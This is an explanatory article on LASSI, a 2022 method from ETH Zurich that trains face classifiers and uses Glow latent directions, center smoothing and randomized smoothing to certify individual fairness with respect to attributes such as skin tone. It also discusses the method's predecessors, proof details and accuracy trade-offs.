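# LASSI: Certified Individual Fairness for Image Classifiers

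## Individual fairness and the problem that images posed before 2021

LASSI is a method for training image classifiers and then proving, for each photograph, that they treat similar people alike. Given a picture of a face, it can show with high probability that the classifier's answer would stay the same if the person had paler or darker skin. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues at ETH Zurich presented LASSI at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022, in the paper it is named after, *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*.

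### Similar people, similar decisions

The requirement behind LASSI is about a decade older. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that two people who are similar with respect to some task should receive similar decisions, a requirement known as individual fairness. Let M be a classifier that gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, say a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of a refusal. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the task at hand, and let D measure how different two distributions are. M is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

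D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

If D is the ordinary difference in probability, the approval chances of two applicants at distance 0.05 may differ by at most five percentage points. Even a classifier that gives everybody the same distribution satisfies this condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful classifier among those that comply. They admit that almost everything depends on d. They wanted this metric to be public and open to debate, expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and considered justifying access to such a metric one of the hardest parts of their framework.

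LASSI works with a coarser, yes-or-no version. A function φ(x, x') equals 1 if two individuals count as similar and 0 otherwise, the classifier outputs a single class, and the rule becomes:

if φ(x, x') = 1, then M(x) = M(x').

This kind of similarity is usually not transitive. Suppose φ treats two incomes as similar when they are within 1,000 euros of each other. A series of small steps, each between similar people, can then connect a poor applicant to a rich one, so a classifier that gave the same answer to every pair of similar people would have to give everyone the same answer. It is therefore more sensible to prove fairness for one person at a time. Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, tried to prove for each person x that everyone similar to x gets the same class as x, and reported the percentage of people for whom the proof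 succeeded. LASSI's certified fairness is the same sort of percentage.

Group fairness is the main alternative. Its best-known form, statistical parity, requires that members of a protected group receive positive decisions at the same rate as the population as a whole. It is easy to measure, but Dwork and colleagues give examples in which the rates match and individuals still fare badly. In one, a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but picks unqualified ones, so that their failure seems to justify later discrimination. Individual fairness rules this out if the metric places the qualified minority candidates who were passed over close to the other candidates the firm invites. It doesn't guarantee statistical parity, because the average treatment of two groups may differ widely if the metric places them far apart.

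### Regulator, producer, consumer

The party that trains a classifier often has no reason to care about either kind of fairness. Deleting the sensitive column from its data doesn't help much, since other columns reveal the same information; a home address, for example, can indicate race. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu et al., 2013) therefore proposes that an impartial party convert the raw data into a new representation, and that vendors build classifiers only on that. The representation describes each person as a set of probabilities over a few prototypes. Training balances three aims: the two groups should map to the prototypes at equal average rates, the prototypes should preserve as much of the original data as possible, and they should predict the label.

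One advantage of this setup is that the impartial party doesn't need to know the vendors' aims. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) assumes third parties whose objectives are unknown. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) had already defined the roles that LASSI inherits. A data regulator oversees fair use, a data producer prepares the representation, and a data user, called the data consumer in later papers, makes decisions from it. For a loan, these might be a government authority, a credit bureau and a bank. In LASSI's line of work, the regulator defines who counts as similar.

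McNamara and colleagues point out that the evidence for most early representations was only that some particular classifier had failed to discriminate. They add that a consumer who cares only about accuracy may even have an incentive to show the regulator a weak classifier that makes the representation look fair. According to *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), by Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth, the benefits of such representations depend critically on how thoroughly the producer has removed the links between the new features and the protected characteristics, which is a problem for any auditor who has to certify the result. McNamara and colleagues proved bounds, but these concern a whole population, so they can't show that a particular applicant was treated like her counterparts.

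### LCIFR: a proof for each row of a table

Ruoss and colleagues provided such a proof for tabular data. Their tool, LCIFR, is the direct predecessor of LASSI, and the two share several authors.

The regulator first writes φ as a logical formula over the columns of the table, which anyone can read and argue about. Under one such formula, two people are similar if all their categorical attributes except race agree and each numerical attribute differs by at most some α.

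The producer then trains an encoder f, a small neural network that maps a row x to a representation r = f(x). During training, an optimiser alternates between searching for a counterexample (a person x' who is similar to x but whose representation is too far from r) and adjusting the network to bring the two representations closer. Training an auxiliary classifier alongside the encoder keeps the representation useful for prediction.

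Training alone gives no guarantee, so the producer next computes ρ, the largest amount by which any coordinate of the representation can change as x' ranges over all people similar to x. There are usually infinitely many such people, so the producer cannot check them one by one. But the encoder consists of linear steps and ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, so the producer can write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can solve such problems exactly. The consumer receives only r and ρ, and has to show that its classifier gives the same answer throughout the box of radius ρ around r. It does not need to know φ or x.

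In the main experiments the consumer used logistic regression, which approves an applicant when a weighted sum of the coordinates of r, plus a constant, is above zero. If no coordinate moves by more than ρ, that score can fall by at most ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank approves a loan applicant with a score of 0.8 and the absolute weights add up to 5. With ρ = 0.1 the score can't drop below 0.3, so every similar applicant is also approved. With ρ = 0.2 the bound is −0.2 and the certificate fails. It can fail even when every similar applicant would be approved, because the box also contains points that no similar applicant maps to. The reported percentages are therefore lower bounds.

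On the German Credit dataset, which labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, Ruoss and colleagues first counted applicants as similar if they differed only in gender. LCIFR raised the certified share of test applicants from 88.5% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. This case is fairly easy because only one two-valued column can change, so each applicant has a single counterpart and running the classifier on both would settle the matter. A harder rule also let the numerical columns vary by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Under this rule, LCIFR raised the certified share from 68.0% to 95.5%, but accuracy was only 70.0%, slightly worse than approving everyone, since 71% of the test applicants are good risks. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 49.8%, no better than random guessing, so the classifier had become fair largely by no longer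 distinguishing between applicants.

The Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, gives better evidence for the method. The same kind of rule raised certification there from 47.5% to 97.6%, while balanced accuracy fell only from 74.7% to 70.8%.

### Where the recipe breaks down for photographs

A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels is stored as 12,288 numbers, no single one of which represents skin tone. Making a face paler changes thousands of pixels at once, by amounts that depend on the lighting, the pose and where the hair falls. A formula that lets every pixel vary by a small α is easy to write, but it only describes the same photograph with a little speckle, which is not a difference that matters for fairness.

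The solver is also hard to scale. Each ReLU unit that could be either on or off adds a yes-or-no variable, which can double the number of combinations. LCIFR's encoders had at most 20 hidden neurons, and certification took 0.28 seconds per person on German Credit. With 200 hidden neurons on Adult, the exact solver took 31.9 seconds. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that nobody had shown exact methods to work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and that even networks of that size needed a kind of training that made them less expressive.

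The solver seems the easier of the two obstacles to overcome. Ruoss and colleagues also tried a relaxed version of the problem on their larger network. It took 1.13 seconds per person and certified 91.4% of people, compared with 92.6% for the exact solver. For images, they suggested using newer approximate verifiers. But even a fast verifier needs a precise description of the set of similar faces it must check, and nobody had managed to write one.

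### Glow: a space in which faces can vary

A generative model learns to produce new images resembling those it was trained on, typically by decoding a vector of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. Small changes to the latent code of a face tend to alter the face in ways people can describe, unlike small changes to its pixels. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) presented a normalizing flow, a type of generative model in which every step can be reversed. The model maps an image x to a latent code z = E(x), and the inverse of E recovers the same image.

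Neural networks aren't invertible in general, so the construction uses coupling layers, which can be inverted without inverting the networks inside them. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves and leaves the second unchanged. A neural network computes a scale s and a shift t from the second half, and the layer multiplies the first half by s and adds t. To invert the layer, one feeds the unchanged half to the same network to get the same s and t, then subtracts t and divides by s. Glow stacks many such layers, with invertible mixing steps in between so that every part of the image eventually influences every other.

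Generative adversarial networks (GANs) made the more famous fake faces of those years, but a standard GAN only turns codes into images. It has no encoder, so there is no direct way to find the code of a given photograph. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder but infers the code only approximately, so the decoded image may show a slightly different face. That is good enough for most purposes, but a certificate meant for one person would then cover the neighbours of the decoded face instead of the neighbours of that person's face. A flow decodes a photograph's unmodified code back to the same photograph.

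Kingma and Dhariwal also showed how to find a meaningful direction in latent space. They trained Glow on 27,000 celebrity portraits without labels, then used labels to find the average code of the smiling portraits and subtract the average code of the rest. Moving a portrait's code along this difference makes the person smile more or less, and the same method works for blond hair or youth. Their evidence is a panel of edited faces that look right, and they did not measure what else changes. Still, a regulator could use such a direction in a rule that treats people as similar if their codes differ only by a limited step along it. LASSI turns this idea into its similarity set.

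### Randomized smoothing: a proof by majority vote

The second tool dispenses with the solver. Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new one from it. To classify an input, it adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ many times over, runs f on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used the idea to obtain guarantees; Cohen and colleagues proved the tightest possible one. If the winning class has probability at least p_A under the noise, and every other class has probability at most p_B, then the vote cannot change for any shift of the input shorter than

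d_rs = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% roughly 1, and 97.7% roughly 2. The radius is half the gap between the winner and runner-up on that scale, multiplied by the noise level σ. It is about 1.28σ if the vote splits 90 to 10, and about 2.33σ if it splits 99 to 1.

The reason is easiest to see with two classes. Shifting the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, which can change their votes. Cohen and colleagues show that the winning class loses the most votes when f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In that case, a shift of length s lowers the winner's position on the bell curve by s/σ, and the winner keeps its majority as long as the position stays above zero. The argument doesn't depend on the internal structure of f, so f can be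 any size.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class and 100,000 more to put a lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance that a reported radius was wrong. Sampling also caps the radius at just under 4σ, even if all 100,000 copies agree. More noise raises this cap but also obscures the image. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, their classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of images, and on 49% it was both right and provably stable within a radius of 0.5. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, which is slow, but the base classifier was a 50-layer network, and no other certified method had been shown to work at that scale.

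Smoothing would do little for fairness if applied directly to pixels. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in 1,000 pixels, far less than it takes to alter the skin tone of a face. Smoothing becomes useful in a good representation, where similar faces should already lie close together. There it can replace the solver in the data consumer's half of an LCIFR-style proof. The data producer's half requires a bound on how far a vector can move, which a vote between classes cannot provide, so LASSI uses a related technique called center smoothing for that half.

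## The first version, October 2021: defining similar faces and proving equal treatment

Peychev and colleagues first submitted LASSI in October 2021 to ICLR 2022, a machine learning conference. They later changed the networks and the training, but kept that version's definition of similar faces as points on a line in Glow's latent space. They also kept its proof, which combines center smoothing with randomized smoothing to show that a classifier gives every face on the line the same answer.

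### A straight line of similar faces

The submission counts two people as similar if they differ only in sensitive attributes, such as skin tone. To make this precise, Peychev and colleagues borrowed the difference of averages that Kingma and Dhariwal had used to make portraits smile. They worked with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. For pale skin, the difference between the average codes with and without the label is

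a = z_pos − z_neg.

If z = E(x) is the code of a photograph x, its similarity set is

S(x) = {z + t·a, where |t| ≤ ε}.

This is a line segment with the original photograph in the middle, paler versions of the face on one side and darker versions on the other. For CelebA, Peychev and colleagues set ε = 1. Moving the average code of the non-pale photographs to t = 1 turns it into the average code of the pale ones, and t = −1 lies equally far in the opposite direction. The distance depends on the attribute. For photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, they report that the attribute vector is 7.8 units long for youth, 11.5 for pale skin and 15.8 for blond hair.

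The similarity specification includes the Glow model, the vector a and the limit ε, so a regulator has to approve all three. People can't read this specification as they can LCIFR's logical formulas, but anyone with the model can decode points on the segment and look at the faces. SRI Lab's *LASSI*, the official code release, includes the trained Glow models and the attribute vectors. According to its instructions, recomputing the vectors on different hardware may not give exactly the same numbers, so a regulator would do better to publish the vector itself than the method for computing it.

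The decoder turns the segment into a curve of images. Glow is nonlinear, so equal steps in t can change one pixel a lot and another hardly at all, and the same pixel may change quickly at one end of the segment and slowly at the other. Work on robustness usually describes similar inputs with a ball, meaning all images within some pixel distance of x. But here, a ball large enough to reach both ends of the curve also contains every other image within that distance in the 12,288-dimensional pixel space, and most of those differ from x in ways unrelated to skin tone. A smaller ball leaves out the palest and darkest versions of the face, which matter most for fairness. In latent space, z, a and ε are enough to describe all the infinitely many images on the curve.

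The definition extends to several attributes, each with its own vector and its own amount of change. For pale skin and youth together, the similar codes are

z + t₁·a_pale + t₂·a_young, where √(t₁² + t₂²) ≤ ε.

The pairs (t₁, t₂) fill a disc, so a face that differs by a full step in skin tone counts as similar only if its age is unchanged. With ε = 1, two attributes that change equally can each move by at most 0.71, and three by at most 0.58. The disc suits the proof because the smoothing theorems limit the length of a shift. A regulator who wanted to allow a full step in both attributes at once could choose a larger ε, but the certificate would be harder to obtain.

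### Center smoothing along the line

The data producer has to show that the representations of all these faces lie close together. As in LCIFR, training pulls them together but doesn't guarantee that they are close. In the 2021 version, the producer computes R(z) by decoding z into an image and running an image network on it. The 2022 version applies a network directly to z, and the proof works for both versions.

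*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extended randomized smoothing to functions whose outputs are vectors, images or anything else with a measurable distance between them. It adds noise to the input many times, computes the output for each noisy copy, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of these outputs. A few extreme outputs hardly affect this centre, though they would shift an average a lot.

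An overlap argument shows why the centre can't move far. Let x' be an input close to x, and suppose a ball of radius R around the centre for x contains more than half of the outputs that noise around x' produces. The smallest ball for x' contains at least half of those outputs, and its radius is at most R. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the balls must have a point in common. Each centre is at most R away from that point, so the centres are at most 2R apart.

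This argument needs an R that works for every x' within distance ε, and the producer cannot visit them all. Cohen and colleagues' bound solves the problem: shifting the input by ε lowers any probability by at most ε/σ on the bell-curve scale. The producer therefore picks a ball that contains a larger share p of the outputs at x itself,

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/2 + Δ) + ε/σ),

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a probability and Δ is a small margin for sampling error. Even after the worst possible shift, more than half of the outputs remain inside.

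Peychev and colleagues apply this to a function of a single number, g(t) = R(z + t·a). The noise has standard deviation σ_cs = 0.65 and affects only t, so every noisy copy is the same face with a different skin tone. About one copy in eight falls beyond the ends of the segment. Adding noise to the whole latent code instead would destroy nearly all of the face. The full step for pale skin is 11.5 units long, so to keep the same ratio of shift to noise in all 12,288 directions, the producer would have to add noise vectors with a typical length of about 830.

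With ε = 1, σ_cs = 0.65 and Δ = 0.05, the default in Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, p is about 0.95. Because the producer has only a sample of 10,000 outputs, it adds a safety margin of 1.6 percentage points, and R becomes the radius of a ball containing about 97% of the sampled representations. Finding the smallest such ball exactly can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein center the ball on the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The resulting ball is at most twice as large as the smallest one. This approximation raises the bound from 2R to 3R, so a large part of the certified distance is a safety allowance.

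The choice of σ_cs is a compromise. On validation photographs, an ordinarily trained model had a mean certified distance for pale skin of 42.3 at σ_cs = 0.5, 33.4 at 0.65 and 34.2 at 0.75. The formula for p suggests that this is because too little noise pushes the required share towards 100%, so the ball has to reach almost the most extreme sample, while too much noise spreads the representations out.

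### The certification algorithm

To certify a photograph x, the producer and the consumer go through four steps:

1. The producer computes z = E(x) and runs center smoothing at t = 0, with 10,000 samples to find the centre r_cs and 10,000 to find the radius d_cs.
2. It passes r_cs and d_cs to the consumer, just as an LCIFR producer passes on r and ρ.
3. The consumer applies randomized smoothing to its classifier C at the point r_cs. With 2,000 noisy copies for the first guess and 100,000 for the bound, this gives the radius d_rs.
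4. If d_cs < d_rs, the algorithm returns "Certified".

Either kind of smoothing can also abstain when its samples are inconclusive, and then there is no certificate. As with LCIFR, a missing certificate doesn't show that the classifier treats anyone unfairly.

The 2021 submission required d_cs ≤ d_rs. Peychev and colleagues changed this to d_cs < d_rs in the final version, which is correct because randomized smoothing only covers shifts shorter than d_rs. The change matters only when the two radii are equal.

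A certificate applies to the smoothed model M, which consists of the encoder E, the smoothed representation R̂ and the smoothed classifier Ĉ. A consumer who certified this model and then used the unsmoothed network to save time would lose the guarantee.

### Why comparing two radii is enough

The theorem in the final paper is that if the algorithm returns "Certified" for x, then with probability at least 1 − α_cs − α_rs,

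M(x') = M(x) for all x' in the similarity set of x.

Here α_cs and α_rs are the error probabilities that the producer and the consumer allow for their sampling. The proof follows one similar image x' through the model. Glow is invertible, so the code of x' is exactly z' = z + t'·a for some t' between −ε and ε.

The model then smooths the representation of x' by adding noise along a, starting from z'. This is the same as adding noise around t' on the line through z, so R̂(z') is the value at t' of the function whose movement the producer has bounded. R̂(z') therefore lies within d_cs of r_cs. The smoothed classifier assigns the same class everywhere within d_rs of r_cs, and d_rs is larger than d_cs, so x' gets the same class as x. With several attributes, t' becomes a short list of numbers and the rest of the argument stays the same.

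The sampled d_cs may be too small, or the sampled d_rs may be too large. By the union bound, the chance of at least one of these errors is at most the sum of their individual chances, whether or not they are independent. Peychev and colleagues set α_cs = 0.01 and α_rs = 0.001 in both versions, so the stated confidence is 98.9%. This confidence applies to each photograph separately, so the theorem would allow an average of up to 11 wrong certificates per 1,000 photographs.

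### The radii in practice

The final paper's validation results, which cover 311 CelebA photographs and a classifier that decides whether a person is smiling, show that the comparison is demanding. With only ordinary training, the Naive model has a mean d_cs of 33.4 for pale skin and 8.2 for youth.

With two classes, the randomized smoothing radius simplifies to d_rs = σ_rs·Φ⁻¹(p_A). At σ_rs = 10, a photograph with the mean radius for youth needs Φ⁻¹(p_A) above 0.82, so the winning class must have a probability of at least 0.79. For pale skin, Φ⁻¹(p_A) must exceed 3.34, which requires a probability of about 0.9996. Because the consumer must also allow for sampling error, at most about two dozen of the 100,000 noisy copies may get the other class in the pale skin case.

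Raising σ_rs lowers the required probability but makes the classifier less sure of its answer. Sampling also limits d_rs to about 3.8σ_rs with 100,000 copies, so a smaller σ_rs lowers that limit. The table shows the probability required for a photograph with the mean d_cs and the share of photographs that the algorithm certified.

| σ_rs | Largest possible d_rs | p_A needed, youth | Certified, youth | p_A needed, pale skin | Certified, pale skin |
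|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | out of reach | 4.8% | out of reach | 0% |
| 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.9995 | 36.3% | out of reach | 0% |
| 5 | 19 | 0.95 | 58.8% | out of reach | 0% |
| 10 | 38 | 0.79 | 58.2% | 0.9996 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 95 | 0.63 | 39.5% | 0.91 | 0% |

Some photographs have a d_cs well below the mean, which is why the algorithm certified a few for youth even at σ_rs = 1. With pale skin as the sensitive attribute, the best setting certified three of 311 photographs. At σ_rs = 25 the required probability is only 0.91, but the noise is so strong that the classifier didn't reach it for any of them.

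Tuning the noise therefore can't fix the Naive model, so the producer has to make d_cs smaller. Adding similar faces to the training data, as the DataAug baseline does, lowered the mean radius for pale skin to 14.5. At σ_rs = 10, this lowers the required probability to 0.93, and the algorithm certified 31.5% of the photographs.

The radii are meaningful only relative to the scale of the representation. If the producer doubled every number in the representation, d_cs would double too, and a consumer could get the old result back by doubling σ_rs. The distance between similar faces therefore matters only in comparison with the distance between smiling and unsmiling ones.

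### One similar person, or all of them at once?

LASSI's theorem puts "for all x'" inside the probability, so with 98.9% confidence, everyone in the similarity set gets the same class. This is stronger than a separate 98.9% guarantee for each similar person, because the set is infinite and small risks can add up. Peychev and colleagues take the stronger form from Kumar and Goldstein, who state their theorem for the sampled procedure the same way.

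The published proof supports only the weaker form. With exact centres, the overlap argument holds for every x' at once because it involves no chance. But the sampled centre for each x' comes from its own random draws, and Kumar and Goldstein define it as a point that is good enough with probability at least 1 − α₁. In the appendix, they pick one x', assume that its sampled centre is good enough, and derive the bound. They never show that the sampled centres for all x' are good enough at once. The estimate of R does not have this problem, because the producer estimates R once, at x, and uses the same estimate for every x'.

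The gap matters most to an auditor who tests many versions of one face. Kumar and Goldstein split their 1% error equally between the centre and the radius. If LASSI's α_cs is split the same way, each additional similar face adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the possible error. The guarantee is still 98.9% for one similar face, but for 100 different skin tones, the guaranteed probability that all of them get the same classification drops to about 49%. The real error is probably much smaller than this worst case, because a poor centre changes the outcome only if it falls on the other side of the classifier's boundary.

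The theorem can be repaired by applying it to an idealised model that uses exact centres. If the ball of radius R around r_cs contains more than half of the outputs for every x', then by the overlap argument every exact centre lies within 2R of r_cs, well inside the certified 3R. The guarantee then holds for all x' at the stated confidence. But nobody can run this model, because computing an exact centre would take infinitely many samples. The classifier half of the theorem is already idealised in this way, because Cohen and colleagues' guarantee applies to the exact majority vote, which a working system can only estimate, with a small chance of error at each prediction.

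Peychev and colleagues ran one direct test of their certificates. For each of 312 test photographs, they compared the model's answer on the original with its answers at the two ends of the segment. They repeated this for 150 combinations of model, task, sensitive attribute and random seed. In 142 combinations, no certified photograph had a mismatch, and in the other eight, one did. They point out that one photograph in 312 is 0.32%, within the 1.1% error they allow, but it would be fairer to divide by the number of certified photographs, which is much smaller for some of the baselines. The test suggests that wrong certificates are rare at the ends of the segment, but it did not check the skin tones in between.

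## From the first version to ECCV 2022: training, cost and results on faces

With ordinary training, the representations of similar faces end up so far apart that almost no photograph receives a certificate. LASSI's training therefore penalises this distance. Peychev and colleagues kept that idea, but between autumn 2021 and summer 2022 they replaced the network, dropped one of the losses and cut the time per certificate from a minute or more to a few seconds. The redesign greatly raised certified fairness but also lowered accuracy, which is easy to miss in the paper's main comparison.

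### Pulling similar faces together

For a photograph x with latent code z and similarity set S(x), the adversarial loss is the distance from R(z) to the farthest representation of a similar face:

L_adv(x) = max ‖R(z) − R(z')‖, over all z' in S(x).

Robustness researchers usually look for such a worst case by following the network's gradient. Peychev and colleagues instead draw k points at random from the similarity set and keep the farthest. This simpler search is reasonable because the set is only a line segment. With ten points, for example, there is a 65% chance that at least one falls in the outermost tenth of the segment, and training returns to each photograph many times. Missing the true maximum makes training less effective but can't invalidate a certificate, because center smoothing measures the distances again after training.

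This loss does not quite match the certificate. In the final version, the ball that determines d_cs has to hold about 97% of the noisy copies, which lie up to about 1.4 steps from the original face. Training draws similar faces only from within one step, so the certified distance depends partly on faces outside the similarity set, which the adversarial loss ignores.

A network that mapped every face to the same point would bring the adversarial loss to zero but be useless. The producer therefore trains an auxiliary classifier together with R and adds its classification loss, the usual cross-entropy between the predicted class and the true label. The consumer trains its own classifier instead of using the auxiliary one. It adds Gaussian noise to the finished representations during training so that the classifier learns to classify the noisy copies used in the later vote. These representations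 are unsmoothed, because running center smoothing on every training image would take too much computation and the smoothed output is usually close to the unsmoothed one.

The final version has a third, optional term for producers who don't know what the consumer will predict. A second network Q tries to recover the latent code from the representation, and the reconstruction loss is its error:

L_recon(x) = ‖z − Q(R(z))‖.

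The reconstruction loss is lower when R keeps the features that distinguish one face from another. This conflicts with the adversarial loss, because a perfect reconstruction would include skin tone, which R should leave out. The producer minimises a weighted sum of the losses, and the weights determine how much of the sensitive attribute remains.

### The scaling loophole

In October 2021, Peychev and colleagues noticed that a network can make the adversarial loss as small as it likes without treating anyone more fairly. Take a representation R and a classifier C, and replace them with

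R'(z) = R(z)/c and C'(r) = C(c·r)

for some large constant c. The two changes cancel out, so every face gets the same class as before and the classification loss stays the same. The adversarial loss falls by a factor of c.

None of this helps with certification, because d_rs shrinks by the same factor as d_cs. If d_cs was 30 and d_rs was 20, dividing both by 100 gives 0.3 and 0.2, and the certificate still fails.

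The October remedy was a contrastive loss, which compares all pairs of photographs in a training batch. Let d be the distance between the representations of two photographs. The penalty for the pair is

max(0, d − δ) if they have the same label, and max(0, 2δ − d) if they have different labels.

The experiments use δ = 10, so two smiling faces should be at most 10 units apart, and a smiling and an unsmiling face should be at least 20 units apart. Shrinking the whole representation by a factor of 100 would now add a penalty of almost 20 for every pair with different labels.

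These numbers also allow for a certificate. Suppose no pair in the data incurs a penalty and the consumer assigns each point to the class of its nearest neighbour. A point on the boundary is then equally far from the nearest smiling face and the nearest unsmiling one. If that distance were less than 10 units, the two faces would be less than 20 units apart and would incur a penalty. So every face is at least 10 units from the boundary, and similar faces can move by nearly that much without changing class. Real training doesn't reach zero penalty, and the consumer's classifier needn't work this way, but this idealized case explains why the loss suits the proof.

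The final version drops the contrastive loss and relies on normalization alone. Normalizing the output of R fixes its overall scale, so dividing everything by 100 has no effect. This is simpler and needs no labels, so it better suits a producer who doesn't know the consumer's task. In theory it is also a weaker remedy, because smiling and unsmiling faces could still end up close together if other features, such as hair or background, kept the representations spread out. Only the classification loss works against this, though the results below suggest that it was enough in practice.

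### From decoded images to latent codes

The image network in the 2021 design was a ResNet-18, a standard model with 18 layers. Center smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies, and each had to pass through both the Glow decoder and the ResNet. Certifying one photograph took about 64 seconds on four graphics cards, so Peychev and colleagues evaluated only 156 test photographs. In the November 2021 version, they gave the time as up to three minutes.

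In the ECCV 2022 version, R is a small fully connected network that takes the latent code directly as input. The decoder is no longer part of the model, and producing a similar face takes one vector addition, z + t·a. Certifying a photograph takes at most six seconds.

Training benefits in the same way. The 2021 adversarial loss required the producer to decode k extra images for each photograph at every step. With the new design, the producer can encode the whole collection once, store the codes, and then train R without Glow. SRI Lab's code release includes scripts for encoding and storing the collection.

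Faster certification made a much broader evaluation practical. At six seconds per photograph, the 150 combinations in the final paper's check of its certificates take a little over three days to certify, whereas at 64 seconds they would have taken about five weeks on the four cards.

Glow is invertible, so converting images to latent codes loses no information. But a ResNet's architecture exploits the fact that neighbouring pixels are related and that a mouth looks much the same anywhere in the picture. A fully connected network has to learn these patterns from scratch, using codes from a model trained to generate faces rather than recognise smiles.

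### Results for smiling and pale skin

Both versions include the same main test: the classifier decides whether a person in CelebA is smiling, and skin tone is the sensitive attribute.

| Version | Model | Accuracy | Certified fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Baseline | 93.6% | 10.9% |
| October 2021 | Adversarial loss | 91.0% | 55.8% |
| October 2021 | Adversarial and contrastive loss | 90.4% | 78.9% |
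| ECCV 2022 | Naive | 86.3% | 0.6% |
| ECCV 2022 | DataAug | 85.7% | 12.2% |
| ECCV 2022 | LASSI | 85.9% | 98.0% |

The October rows are fairly rough. Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of photographs out of 156, which suggests a single training run per model, and the full method classifies five fewer photographs correctly than the baseline. Peychev and colleagues also chose each model's noise level to get the highest certified fairness without a major loss of accuracy. They mention no separate validation photographs for this choice, so the percentages may be a little too high. For the final version, they used 312 test photographs, averaged the results over five random seeds, and tuned on other photographs.

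The gain from training is far too large to be due to sampling chance. In October the adversarial loss raised the number of certified photographs from 17 to 87, and the contrastive loss added another 36. The noise levels also suggest that the loophole was a real problem. With the adversarial loss alone, the best σ_rs was 1, which limits the certified radius to about 4, so the similar faces that passed must have been very close together. Raising the noise further evidently didn't help. Peychev and colleagues suspect that the loss had also pulled smiling and unsmiling faces together. Once the contrastive loss kept them apart, the best σ_rs went back up to 10.

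In the final version, LASSI certifies about 306 of 312 photographs, compared with about 38 for DataAug and two for Naive. DataAug is the more useful comparison because it trains on the same kind of similar faces as LASSI, but without the penalty on the distance between them. Training a network on many skin tones with the same label teaches it to classify them the same way, but their representations can still be far apart, and then the proof fails. On the validation photographs, DataAug's certified share was higher, at 31.5%, but still far below LASSI's.

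LASSI's improvement over the baseline grew from 68 percentage points in October to 97 in the final version. Its score rose by 19 points, and the rest of the growth came from the baseline, which fell from 10.9% to 0.6% after the change of network.

### What happened to accuracy

Peychev and colleagues conclude that LASSI raises certified fairness without significantly affecting accuracy. This is true compared with Naive, where the difference is 0.4 percentage points, or about one photograph in 312. But Naive uses the same small network on the same latent codes as LASSI. A consumer who didn't want certificates would probably use an ordinary image network. In the final paper's appendix, a plain ResNet-18 recognises smiles with 90.9% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for LASSI, which means LASSI makes about one and a half times as many mistakes.

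The Naive model, at 86.3%, already has nearly all of the loss, so the fairness training accounts for very little of it. Smoothing might account for some, since the plain ResNet isn't smoothed. But the October baseline was a smoothed ResNet-18 and still got 93.6% right, which makes this less likely, although with 156 photographs that number could easily be off by four points. The switch to latent codes and a simpler network is the more plausible cause.

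The two designs can be compared by the share of photographs that each both classifies correctly and certifies. Neither version reports this share, but the percentages in the table set limits on it. In October it was at most 78.9%, because no more than that were certified. In the final version it is at least 83.9%, since only 2.0% of photographs lack a certificate and 14.1% are misclassified. By this measure the redesign was an improvement despite the loss of accuracy, although the two versions used different test samples. A consumer who cares more about recognising smiles than about certificates would still have reason to prefer the October model.

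Roughly half of the people in CelebA are smiling, so a classifier that gave everyone the same answer would be right about half the time. LASSI is more accurate than that, so it at least did not become fair that way.

### How hard to pull

The share of photographs certified depends heavily on the weight of the adversarial loss. For pale skin, Peychev and colleagues certified 66.2% of the validation photographs with a weight of 0.025 and 98.1% with 0.05.

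Such a jump can happen because certification is all or nothing and depends on whether d_cs is below d_rs. If training leaves d_cs just above d_rs for many photographs, a modest further reduction in d_cs certifies a large number of them at once. A modest increase can likewise lose many certificates, so a producer who changes the data, the attribute or the network can't assume that an old weight will still work. The producer has to check it on validation photographs, using a stand-in for the consumer's classifier.

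### More attributes, other tasks and other faces

A regulator will rarely care about skin tone alone. In October, Peychev and colleagues certified 80.8% of photographs for youth and 65.4% for pale skin and youth together, compared with 17.3% and 7.1% for the baseline. Accuracy matched the baseline's for youth but fell from 91.7% to 88.5% for the combination. The final version covers up to three attributes at once and certifies 86.5% of photographs for pale skin, youth and blond hair together.

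Some decline is expected. The similarity set for three attributes contains each of the single-attribute segments, so treating the whole set alike is a stricter requirement than treating any one segment alike. Random search during training is also harder, because it has to find the worst combination of changes as well as the worst amount.

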